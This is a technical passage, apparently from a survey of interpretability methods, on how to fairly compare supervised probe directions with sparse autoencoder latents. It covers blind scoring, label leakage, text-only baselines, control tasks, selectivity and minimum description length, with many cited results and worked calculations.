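Even with matched labels and clean splits, a supervised direction has an advantage because it comes with a name. A judge who knows that a direction is called "French" will tend to see French in its top passages, and researchers may score their own method more generously. The usual solution is blind scoring, which SAE researchers already use to compare SAEs with each other.

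In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), people rated 150 features from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B in random order. For nearly all of them, the raters did not know which SAE or layer a feature came from. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) repeated the exercise with five raters, who found three SAE designs about equally interpretable. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used language models as judges and gave them only anonymous identifiers. It also matched the designs on how often the sampled latents were active. The blinded judges still found a difference between designs, naming a concept for every latent of the ordinary SAE and for 84% of those from the most compressed design.

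Blinding does not fix an unequal choice of features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated random neurons at 32.6 out of 100, random SAE latents at 52.8, and latents that the researchers had selected as part of a circuit for a task based on short biographies at 81.5. The difference between selected and random latents was larger than the difference between random latents and random neurons. Anyone who compares a supervised direction, which is selected by construction, with random latents will mostly measure the effect of selection.

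A blind comparison of the two approaches would start with the difference-in-means direction for each concept and the latent that the same labels pick out. The researcher runs both over a large body of ordinary text. The raw values would reveal which method produced each feature, because a latent is exactly zero on most tokens while a dot product almost never is. To prevent this, the researcher sets a cutoff on the supervised direction so that it is active as often as the latent, then rescales both to the same range. The same describer and judge then produce an autointerp score for every feature without being given its name or source.

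The researcher restores the names only after the scoring, then compares them with the blind descriptions. If the describer looks at the direction for "is in French" and writes "words with accented letters", the direction may still have a high AUC, but its name is wrong.

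## Label leakage and the text-only baseline

Giving both methods the same labels does not help if the labels correlate with something other than the concept. Suppose every French example in a dataset comes from a newspaper and every English one from a chat log. A direction that separates newspaper prose from chat will get a near-perfect score for "is in French". Held-out data won't expose the mistake, because those texts come from the same two sources. Label leakage is information that predicts the label in the dataset but is not the concept the label names.

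A clue can be a leak for one concept but not for another. The word "baseball" is a legitimate sign that a text is about baseball, but it is a leak in a sarcasm dataset if most of the sarcastic examples come from a baseball forum.

### How labels leak

Some leaks come from how the data is split into training and test sets. If the test set contains near-copies of training examples, or the same people and places, a probe can score well by memorizing them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the inflated results in an earlier paper to this kind of leak. The earlier work made several rows from each source item and split the rows at random, so the probe trained on rows from the same items as the test rows.

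The classes can also differ in length, wording or layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes that supposedly show whether a language model can tell a test from ordinary use. The test prompts had a median length of 248 characters and the everyday prompts 113, so a probe could have sorted many of them by length alone. The researchers corrected this by sampling everyday prompts to match the length distribution of the test prompts.

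Positive and negative examples may come from different sources, as in AxBench, where different language models write them. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case, using 250 questions from each of three datasets to represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A linear probe on Qwen3-14B told the three types apart with 100% accuracy. When they removed from the activations everything that a linear regression could predict from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance level.

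The test can't establish their conclusion that the separation was entirely due to format, because each reasoning type came from only one dataset. Removing the source therefore also removes the label, and accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented reasoning types. Separating the two explanations would require several reasoning types from the same source.

Finally, the text may contain the label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether a question about events after the model's training cutoff can be told apart from one about earlier events. A probe got 98% right, but features of the text alone got 94–95%, because the year in the question nearly determines the answer. On another task in the same paper, predicting whether the model will refuse to answer or make something up, the probe beat word statistics by 7.4 points.

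### A cue that outweighs the concept

A small calculation shows how a leak can produce a false winner. Suppose half of the texts are positive. Each text has a cue, such as its length, that matches the label 90% of the time, and its activation has a concept signal that matches the label 80% of the time. Given the label, the two are independent. The best classifier adds the evidence from both as log-odds:

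$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}=\pm\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}\pm\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx\pm 2.20\pm 1.39$$

The cue always outweighs the concept signal, so a probe that can use both gives the same answers as one that uses only the cue. The table shows how the same classifiers perform on different test data.

| Classifier | Leaky test data | Cue uninformative | Cue reversed (matches 10% of labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
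| Probe that can use both signals | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Latent that tracks only the concept | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Latent that tracks only the cue | 90% | 50% | 10% |

The probe beats the concept latent by 10 points on the leaky data but loses to it by 30 on clean data. AUC understates this failure. The probe's AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.65, rather than to the chance level of 0.5, because its scores still rank texts slightly by the concept even though its yes-or-no answers don't depend on the concept.

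The last row matters for comparisons with SAEs. If the dictionary also has a latent for the cue, a search with the leaky labels will select it over the concept latent and fail just as the probe does. Leakage therefore favours any method that uses the labels, including a search over SAE latents. A latent chosen by its description is less exposed, and may lose to a supervised direction partly because it can't exploit the leak.

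SAEBench's test with professions and gender creates this situation on purpose. As *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains, the biased classifier trains only on examples where the two attributes go together, such as male professors and female nurses, so it can solve the task with either. The test set contains all four combinations in equal numbers. However, a drop on new data is not always caused by a spurious cue. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a latent whose AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 on shifted data, and finds that spurious correlations were not the main reason for such failures.

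### What six surface features can predict

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) measured label leakage in 14 public benchmarks, most of them about truthfulness, fact-checking or inference. They trained a logistic regression on six features of a text: its number of negation words, whether it opens with one, how often it hedges with words like "probably", its length in words, its average word length, and how varied its vocabulary is. For most benchmarks, they gave the classifier only part of each item, which should not be enough to find the answer.

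| Benchmark | What the classifier saw | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | The answer, without the question | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | The answer, without the question | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | The answer, without the question | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | The second sentence of a pair whose relation is in question | 0.641 |
| VitaminC | The claim, without the evidence | 0.550 |
| BoolQ | The question, without the passage that answers it | 0.525 |

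HaluEval QA pairs correct answers, which average 2.3 words, with invented ones, which average 11.2. A truthfulness probe with an AUC of 0.95 on this benchmark would look excellent but do worse than a text-only classifier that uses little more than answer length. Without its length and regularity features, that classifier's AUC drops to 0.544. HaluBench, a later benchmark, took 10,000 of its examples from HaluEval QA and has the same problem.

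MedHallu pairs the conclusion of a medical abstract with a wrong answer written by a language model, so its two classes have different authors. Length alone gives an AUC of 0.710, so other differences in style account for a good part of the 0.821.

In TruthfulQA the main cue is negation. The word "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. This is less clearly a flaw, because the questions are about common misconceptions and the right answer is often a denial. But a direction that detects denials would score well on TruthfulQA, even though it would be a poor candidate for the network's representation of truth.

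To clean TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues removed the question pairs that contribute most to the leak. Each pair has a correct and an incorrect answer. For pair $i$ and feature $f$, let $\Delta z_{i,f}$ be the difference between the two answers in standard deviations, $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ the average difference over the dataset, and $\beta_f$ the weight that the classifier gives to the feature. The pair's score is

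$$b_i=\sum_{f=1}^{6}|\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\,\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\,\overline{\Delta z}_f>0\},$$

so a feature counts only if it differs in the same direction as in the dataset as a whole. The procedure removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUC is at or below a limit, here 0.53. It then puts back any pair that it can restore without exceeding the limit.

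This kept 476 of the 790 pairs and lowered the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. Refitting was needed to get this low, since a version that scored all pairs only once could not get below 0.583. AFLite, an older method that removes the examples a classifier on text embeddings predicts most easily, left an AUC of 0.603 at the same size. The cleaned set ranked 14 language models much as the full set did, with a rank correlation of 0.915. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the cleaned set.

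Cleaning also removes pairs where the cue was legitimate. It kept only 1 of 10 questions about politics and 3 of 16 about nutrition, compared with 78 of 100 in the general category of misconceptions. The low AUC applies only to these six features, so the 476 pairs may still leak in ways that the features don't measure.

### How to read a text-only baseline

A baseline for any probe or latent is a classifier trained on the same examples, using their text instead of their activations. The usual version is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give more weight to rare words.

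Text-only baselines are most clearly needed in monitoring. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but lost between 15 and 99 points on other datasets. Simple word-count classifiers matched the probes' near-perfect scores, so those scores were not evidence that the probes had found anything in the activations beyond vocabulary. But in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a TF-IDF classifier did significantly worse than the probe.

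A probe's lead over a text-only baseline can depend heavily on the test set. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, as in questions about how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. On types of prompt held out from training, the probes on four base models had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for the best text classifier. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes fell to 0.669–0.840 and the text classifier to 0.640, so the smallest lead was only 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29–42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. The probes therefore partly detect the appearance of harm, which a comparison on XSTest alone would not have revealed.

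In AxBench, a word-counting classifier detected concepts almost exactly as well as latents selected using the labels, so the benchmark's detection task can barely distinguish a good feature from a list of words. Label leakage could explain this result, but many of the concepts are about particular words, and counting words is a reasonable way to detect those.

A strong text-only score doesn't prove that the probe uses the cue. Suppose the concept signal in the earlier calculation matches the label 95% of the time. The text-only classifier still scores 90%, but the probe now follows the concept signal whenever it disagrees with the cue, so it scores 95% whether or not the cue is informative. One can test for reliance on a known cue by removing it from the activations. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) did this with prompt length, which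 alone predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUC of 0.657. A probe reached 0.881 before length was linearly removed and 0.842 afterward, so most of its performance did not depend on length, at least in linear form.

Another check is to trace which features contribute to the probe. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) did this for a probe that separates true statements from false ones and found that one contributing feature responds to proper names and academic institutions. The paper describes this feature as a dataset-specific anchor for truth.

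A weak text-only score rules out only the cues that the text classifier could use. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, predicted whether a model's long chain of reasoning ends in a correct answer. Their probe had an AUC of 0.81. A boosted-tree classifier on eleven text features, such as how often the model backtracks, had an AUC of 0.78 for the smaller of two models and 0.77 for the larger. Logistic regression on the same features did worse, and would have made the probe's lead look bigger. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe must beat the text classifier by 0.05 to count as using information in the activations, and their probe's lead was smaller than that.

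A text classifier that is too strong stops being a test for leakage. Namjoo and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter language model that got 83% on TruthfulQA from the answers alone, but such a model may encode which answers are true. Simple features can't encode the concept, so a baseline built on them must be predicting from a cue. A large text model's success shows only that the answer is recoverable from the text, which is true of almost every concept in this field because the network itself takes the text as input.

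### Grouped splits and matched pairs

To keep a probe from memorizing examples, a researcher can split the data by group, so that everything from one question, person or template goes into either the training set or the test set. This can change which method looks better. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that the comparison between two probing methods on factual statements shifted substantially when the split kept statements about the same subject together.

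Leakage between training and test sets can also lower a score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes to detect when a passage contradicts information stored in the model. Every example had two nearly identical versions with opposite labels. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, and the probe then tended to give the test version the other version's label, which was always wrong. At one layer, the probe's accuracy was 0.244, far below chance, compared with 0.56 when both versions were kept on the same side of the split.

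In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), grouped and ungrouped splits gave AUCs within 0.003 of each other for all five models. This rules out memorized groups as an explanation for the scores, but not a cue that runs through the whole dataset, because such a cue remains under any split. In the audit of HaluEval QA, the AUC was still 0.973 when both answers to a question were kept together.

Matched pairs are meant to remove those cues by making positives and negatives differ only in the concept. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) does this with 340 sentence contexts for each demographic attribute, filling each context with contrasting terms such as "man" and "woman". It also keeps all sentences built from the same context together in either training or test. The context can't leak the label, but the inserted word fully determines it, so a successful probe may have found a representation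 of gender or only of the word "woman".

Abstract concepts have no single word to swap. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built pairs of texts for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took 30,000 short passages from old books as templates and gave each one to two instances of the same language model. One instance wrote a new text with the concept and the other wrote one without it, both imitating the template's sentence structure. From a template in which a teacher wants some girls to understand something, the first instance wrote about Jake, who aims for a million followers, and the second wrote about Sarah, who needs her followers to see a post. A separately prompted classifier then relabelled every text, and only pairs with opposite labels stayed in the dataset. This left between 8,296 and 15,350 texts per concept.

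The method removes differences in author and most differences in structure, but much of the label can still be predicted from the words alone. For ambition, a probe reached 87% on the average of the token vectors at layer 0, which is close to a word count because the network has not yet combined information across tokens. Probes on the last token in later layers reached about 91–92%, so the network's own processing adds only a few points. Words such as "aim" may be part of how a short text expresses ambition, so the 87% may not all be leakage. Randomizing the labels lowered accuracy to about 50%, but this test can't detect leakage because it also breaks the link between the cue and the label.

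Abdelwahab and colleagues think that subtle patterns beyond sentence structure may still reveal the label. They checked only a sample of the pairs to see whether the texts followed their templates. The same generator and prompts also produced both the training and test texts, so good test accuracy may not carry over to text from other sources. Rewriting can also create new leaks. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, some rewritten prompts contained a new answer field that the rewriting model had filled in. After the researchers removed these answers, the probe was more likely to classify the rewrites as tests, so the answers had been hiding part of the effect of format.

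### Reversing the cue

A test set in which the cue favors the wrong answer gives more direct evidence of what a classifier relies on. Namjoo and colleagues made 131 TruthfulQA-style pairs in which the false answer is long, hedged and full of negations, and the true one is short and plain. They tested linear classifiers trained on the frozen activations of nine models. When trained on the full TruthfulQA, the classifier for Llama-3.2-3B preferred the true answer in only 26.7% of these pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance, compared with 63.4% of 131 ordinary pairs. It had evidently learned the style of true answers and relied on it even where it was misleading.

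Training on the cleaned 476 pairs raised this classifier's accuracy on the reversed set to 45.0%, while training on random subsets of the same size left it at about 24%. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly on the reversed set, and none changed significantly on the ordinary pairs. The classifier with only the six surface features got every reversed pair wrong, even after training on the cleaned data. The reversed texts exaggerate the cue so much that even a very small leftover weight on it decides the answer.

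This exaggeration makes a low score harder to interpret. The generator had to state each myth with two negations and a hedge, so it wrote sentences such as one claiming that nothing cleanses toxins like fresh juice. A classifier may fail on such a sentence because it follows the cue or because the sentence is convoluted. Scores far below chance suggest that it follows the cue, since confusion alone should give about 50%. A fall from 90% to 60% could have either cause.

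In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used a milder version. They probed four models for whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world. Their 1,600 training queries included sets of eight about the same scenario, one for each combination of answers, and they kept each set on one side of the split. They also wrote 220 deceptive queries, whose wording is misleading on one of the three points. One states how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists and then asks for that number, so it sounds like a request for live data but contains its own answer. The scores below count a query as correct only if all three answers are right, which guessing would achieve 12.5% of the time.

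| Classifier | Main test (920 queries) | Deceptive queries (220) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| The same plus short character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings from another model (E5) | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probes' lead over the best text classifier grew from 7–9 points to 20–24, so they used information that word counts and E5 missed. Their own scores fell by 30–34 points, which suggests that misleading wording affects them too, although the deceptive queries may simply be harder. Choo and colleagues add that some classes in the training data came mostly from particular benchmarks, and that they can't rule out every stylistic shortcut. The study doesn't include an SAE. To test whether one would do better, one could use the same 1,600 queries to choose a latent for each of the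 three questions, then check whether its score falls as much on the 220.

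## Probe expressivity and control tasks

A probe can score well on a clean dataset even if the network does not represent the concept. Suppose the concept is "is in French" again, but neither the source nor the length of a text gives away its language. A flexible probe could learn word by word from its training examples that "maison" is French, "house" is English, and so on. It would then do well on new texts as long as the activations encode which word the network is processing. High accuracy may therefore reflect what the representation encodes or what the probe can learn by itself. Probe expressivity is how many different labellings a probe can learn, whatever the representation encodes. It is usually measured with control tasks.

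### A random tag for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. They had English text with 45 possible tags, and their probes read the activations of the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. To build the control task, they drew one tag at random for every distinct word in the vocabulary, with the same tag frequencies as in the real data. "Cat" might become a verb and "ran" a number. They then relabelled the whole corpus, so that every "cat" was a verb whatever the sentence around it, and trained the same kind of probe with the same settings on the new labels. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

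$$\text{selectivity}=\text{Acc}_{\text{real}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus whatever guessing yields on the rest.

The table gives the results in percent, first with the default settings and then with each probe limited by a ten-dimensional bottleneck. Selectivity can differ by 0.1 from the difference between the listed accuracies because of rounding.

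| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, bottleneck | Random tags, bottleneck | Selectivity, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer differ by only 0.1 points in accuracy on the real tags. The probe with the hidden layer, which has about 1.07 million weights compared with the linear probe's 46,000, can also learn a meaningless tag for nearly every word. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The bottleneck removed much of this ability while barely reducing accuracy on the real tags, so most of the extra weights were unnecessary. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a network by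 randomly switching off parts of it during training, did not help, and selectivity fell slightly to 4.1.

The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The probe with a hidden layer was better at telling adjectives from nouns, but it often tagged singular names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect it combined two separate signals, "is a name" and "ends in s", into a distinction that the network itself may not make.

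Low selectivity does not prove that a representation lacks the information. On a harder task, where the probe must find the word that each word grammatically depends on, a simple bilinear probe scored 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7, meaning it did slightly better on the random version of the task than on the real one. Its extra 3.3 points could still come from grammatical information that ELMo stores in a form the simpler probe can't extract.

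Selectivity also doesn't measure how much of the accuracy comes from the representation. A selectivity of 26 does not mean that 26 points came from ELMo and 71 from the probe, because the probe may solve the real and control tasks in different ways. Nor does selectivity correct for label leakage. A cue such as text length predicts the real labels but not the random ones, so it inflates selectivity by raising accuracy only on the real task.

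### Why the labels must be consistent

If every occurrence of a word got its own random tag, "cat" might be a verb in one training sentence, an adverb in the next, and an adjective in the test set. Nothing a probe learned in training would carry over to held-out text, so every probe would score at chance there, however flexible it was. Subtracting that score from each probe's accuracy on the real task would subtract the same constant every time.

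*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) studied geographical knowledge in six models. One of its probes predicted whether two countries share a border. For the control, the researchers randomly permuted the answers ten times and retrained the probe. Control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six models, so the selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37 are the original accuracies of 0.81 to 0.87 minus about 0.5. These selectivities show that the probes beat guessing, but a probe with a hundred times as many weights would have got the same control score.

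Shuffled labels measure how much noise a probe can memorize if the probe is scored on its own training examples. On held-out data, they help catch errors in the data split and show how well a search over many latents does by luck. Control tasks measure neither of these. Barez and colleagues describe control tasks simply as assigning random labels to inputs, which leaves out the consistency that makes the labels learnable.

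Items with fixed random labels must also appear in both the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang's control works because common words appear in both. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark one fixed random answer from A to D and repeats the full probe training with five-fold cross-validation. If each question falls into only one fold, it never appears in both training and test data, so its fixed label is no more learnable than a shuffled one.

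Most concepts in comparisons with SAEs belong to whole passages, which rarely repeat. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) used a control task for parts of speech but considered it inapplicable to classifying news articles by topic, where they compared against an untrained network instead. One can often still build a control from something that passages share, such as their website, author or template. For example, each website gets a random label, and passages from every website appear in both training and test data. The control accuracy then shows how well the probe can recognize a website and memorize its label. If the real task uses a grouped split, with whole websites held out, this control is unnecessary because recognizing a familiar website can't help.

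### Should a probe be weak?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe must be bad at memorizing. For them, probing means estimating the mutual information between the representation $R$ and the label $T$, which is how much knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. Let $H(T)$ be the uncertainty before seeing $R$, and $H_q(T\mid R)$ the average number of bits by which the probe $q$ is surprised by the right label. Then

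$$I(T;R)\;\ge\;H(T)-H_q(T\mid R).$$

Every probe gives a lower bound, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest one. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, and there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the answer.

They also object to the control task itself because it makes language artificially unambiguous. "Love", for example, must always be a noun or always a verb. The ideal solution is a lookup table with no learned weights that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Probes therefore get higher selectivity scores for being bad at memorization, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

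Their alternative is a control function $c$, which keeps the real labels and removes information from the representation. They replace the context-dependent activation of each word with one fixed vector per word, and call the difference the gain:

$$\mathcal{G}=I(T;R)-I(T;c(R))$$

The initial uncertainty about English parts of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.23 bits with activations from the language model BERT and to 0.39 with fixed word vectors. BERT's gain over word vectors was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total, so the word itself provides most of the information a probe needs for this task. The estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. The true gain can't be negative, because removing information can't add any, but the estimate can be. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the estimate's error is the difference between how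 badly the two probes fit their data, so the estimate is good only if they fit about equally well.

A theorem in the same paper provides the best answer to the objection. If BERT never gives two sentences the same activations, a sentence can in principle be reconstructed from its activations, so they hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure the same amount of information in BERT, in any other network that preserves the text, and in the text itself. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that research should turn to how easily the information can be extracted, but they don't define ease of extraction.

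For SAEs the consequence is sharper. The code $z$ is computed from the activation $x$, so

$$I(T;z)\le I(T;x),$$

and a perfect probe could never prefer the dictionary. If an SAE has an advantage, it must be that a limited reader gets the concept out of it more easily, with fewer latents, fewer examples or a simpler classifier. Restricting the probe is therefore part of the question in these comparisons, and the researcher has to measure how restrictive it is.

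### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn ease of extraction into a number. Imagine that two people both have the activations but only one has the labels, and she wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. In the online version of the method, she sends a small first block without compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes. Both then train the same probe on what she has sent so far, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain on the larger set and continue. If the blocks are $B_1,\dots,B_S$ and $q_s$ is the probe trained on the first $s$ of them, the total is

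$$L=|B_1|\log_2 K+\sum_{s=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j\in B_s}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{s-1}(y_j\mid x_j)},$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block and $q_{s-1}(y_j\mid x_j)$ is the probability that the latest probe gives to the right label $y_j$ for the activation $x_j$.

For example, suppose a probe has to predict 1,000 yes-or-no labels. It gives each answer a probability of 0.5 until it has seen enough examples, then gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. Each label takes 1 bit to encode before that point and about 0.15 bits after it. If the probe needs 100 examples with one representation and 500 with another, the totals are about 237 and 576 bits. The probe ends up equally accurate with both, but the lower total shows that the concept was much easier to learn from the first representation.

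Voita and Titov used ELMo and the same control task, with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 holds the word vectors, before ELMo takes context into account.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
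| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags, so its selectivity was negative, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. A second version of the method, which counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and prunes those that add more bits than they save, gave similar results. It left 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Code length also depended less than accuracy on arbitrary choices in the probe's design. Across ten designs at layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while the code length was always shorter for the real tags.

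Description length measures effort better than accuracy does, but a leak that is easy to learn will also produce a short code. The length means little on its own, so Voita and Titov compare it with the code length for random tags.

### A random task that the network can learn

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where the control task contradicted other evidence. They left GPT-2 unchanged and trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens, placed before the input, that gets the model to answer with the part of speech. They compared this with two ordinary probes, which are classifiers trained on GPT-2's activations. They also repeated everything on a GPT-2 with random weights, because a probe that learns the task by itself should still do fairly well there.

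| Network | Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained | Two-layer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained | Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random weights | Prefix | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random weights | Two-layer probe | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random weights | Linear probe | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

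The prefix was the least selective method on the trained network, but with random weights it barely beat always guessing the most common tag, which gets 12.58% on the real task and 6.58% on the random one. So the prefix can't learn much by itself, and the 74.48% came from the prefix and the trained network together. A capable model that can adapt its processing to a task can apparently adapt it to a meaningless task too. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

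The comparison doesn't settle which method is the better probe. They suggest that a prefix may fail on the random network because the noise keeps it from learning anything, in which case the failure wouldn't show that the prefix is unable to learn the task itself. But their main point also holds for ordinary probes, and Hewitt and Liang's results already contained an example. The same linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer making it easier to tell which word the network is reading.

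The same problem arises when comparing an SAE's code with raw activations. If the SAE's dictionary has many latents for single words, even a very simple classifier can recognize words from the code, so control accuracy will be high. It therefore helps to report the real and control accuracies separately. Selectivity alone can't show whether a method scored worse because its classifier was too flexible or because its representation makes words easy to recognize.

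### Control labels for a dictionary

The closest precedent for SAEs is research on single neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied methods that rank a model's 768 neurons by how much they reveal about a grammatical property, then train a classifier on the top $k$. Sparse probing follows the same procedure with latents instead of neurons. Researchers had judged rankings by the classifier's accuracy, but Antverg and Belinkov showed that this accuracy depends as much on the classifier as on the ranking. They tested two classifiers, each with three rankings, the reverse of those rankings, and a random ranking, across 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

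In almost half of the cases, good neuron rankings beat random ones and random rankings beat reversed ones, as expected. In the others, one classifier using random or even deliberately bad neurons could beat the other using its supposedly best ones. The classifier that assumes normally distributed activations was usually more accurate, but it was less selective with enough neurons, so part of its success came from memorizing words.

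An SAE's readout also includes pooling over tokens, and its search covers thousands of latents. Suppose a researcher picks the latents with the real labels and uses the random labels only to train the final classifier. With $k=1$, the classifier can then adjust only the cutoff on a latent for French. It will do badly on random labels, which will make the SAE look almost perfectly selective. The dense probe's selectivity is not inflated in this way, because the probe reads all entries of the activation and fits every weight to the random labels.

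A fair control replaces the labels with random ones before the search begins. The choice of latents, the tuning of $k$, the choice between mean and maximum pooling, and the final classifier all have to be rerun on the random labels. Pooling is included because it can make the probe much more expressive. With maximum pooling, a latent that is active on one rare word can mark an entire passage, so the search covers many potential word detectors.

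The probing setup in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) would make a good basis for such a control. It selects 1, 20 or 100 latents by how much information their activity carries about the label, and tunes the classifier by five-fold cross-validation, repeating the selection within every training fold. The control would only require running this whole procedure, including the selection of latents, on random labels. The paper also reports the accuracy of randomly chosen latents on the real labels, but that baseline measures how much the search contributes to finding the concept, not how accurate the full search can be when the labels reflect no concept.

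*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) repeats its whole search with shuffled labels. The search takes the difference in each latent's average activation between two groups of texts and records the largest difference in the dictionary. The largest difference was 31.55 with the real labels and averaged 1.43 over 200 shuffles, none of which reached the real value. The latent that the paper ranks first by another score had a difference of 11.87, also far above what shuffling produced. The choice of measure mattered, because dividing each difference by its variability made shuffled labels look better than real ones. Since the test shuffles individual labels, it rules out chance as the explanation for the search result but can't show whether a latent follows a consistent shortcut.

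*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) treats the search for features as a multiple-testing problem. To limit the share of false discoveries, it proposes knockoffs, which are synthetic counterparts of the features that have no link to the label. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* ranks latents by how strongly they favor a concept and keeps the top 150 in each setting. At least 605 latents pass its threshold in every setting, so the top 150 pass automatically, and the paper doesn't report their passing as a result.

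One could also build the control into the search. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) suggests choosing neurons by selectivity instead of accuracy. For an SAE, this would mean preferring latents that predict the real labels but not the control labels. One would have to average the control score over many random labellings, or the search would select latents that did badly on one of them by chance.

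Synthetic data allows another kind of control. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* generates activations from 16,384 known features and trains SAEs with 4,096 latents, which it assumes will learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. Some of its probing tasks target one of the remaining features. If the dictionary has no latent for that feature, a readout that succeeds must be combining latents for other features.

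### Choosing k and width

It is tempting to think that a readout with one latent can't be expressive, because all it does is compare one number with a cutoff. But someone chose that latent from a large dictionary, and the choice is part of what the readout learns. A standard counting argument gives an upper limit on the number of ways in which a linear classifier on $k$ latents, chosen from $m$, can label $n$ texts:

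$$N\le\binom{m}{k}\cdot 2\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

The first factor is the number of sets of latents, and the rest is the number of labellings that one set allows. The table applies this to AxBench's 144 training texts, which have $2^{144}$ possible labellings (144 bits).

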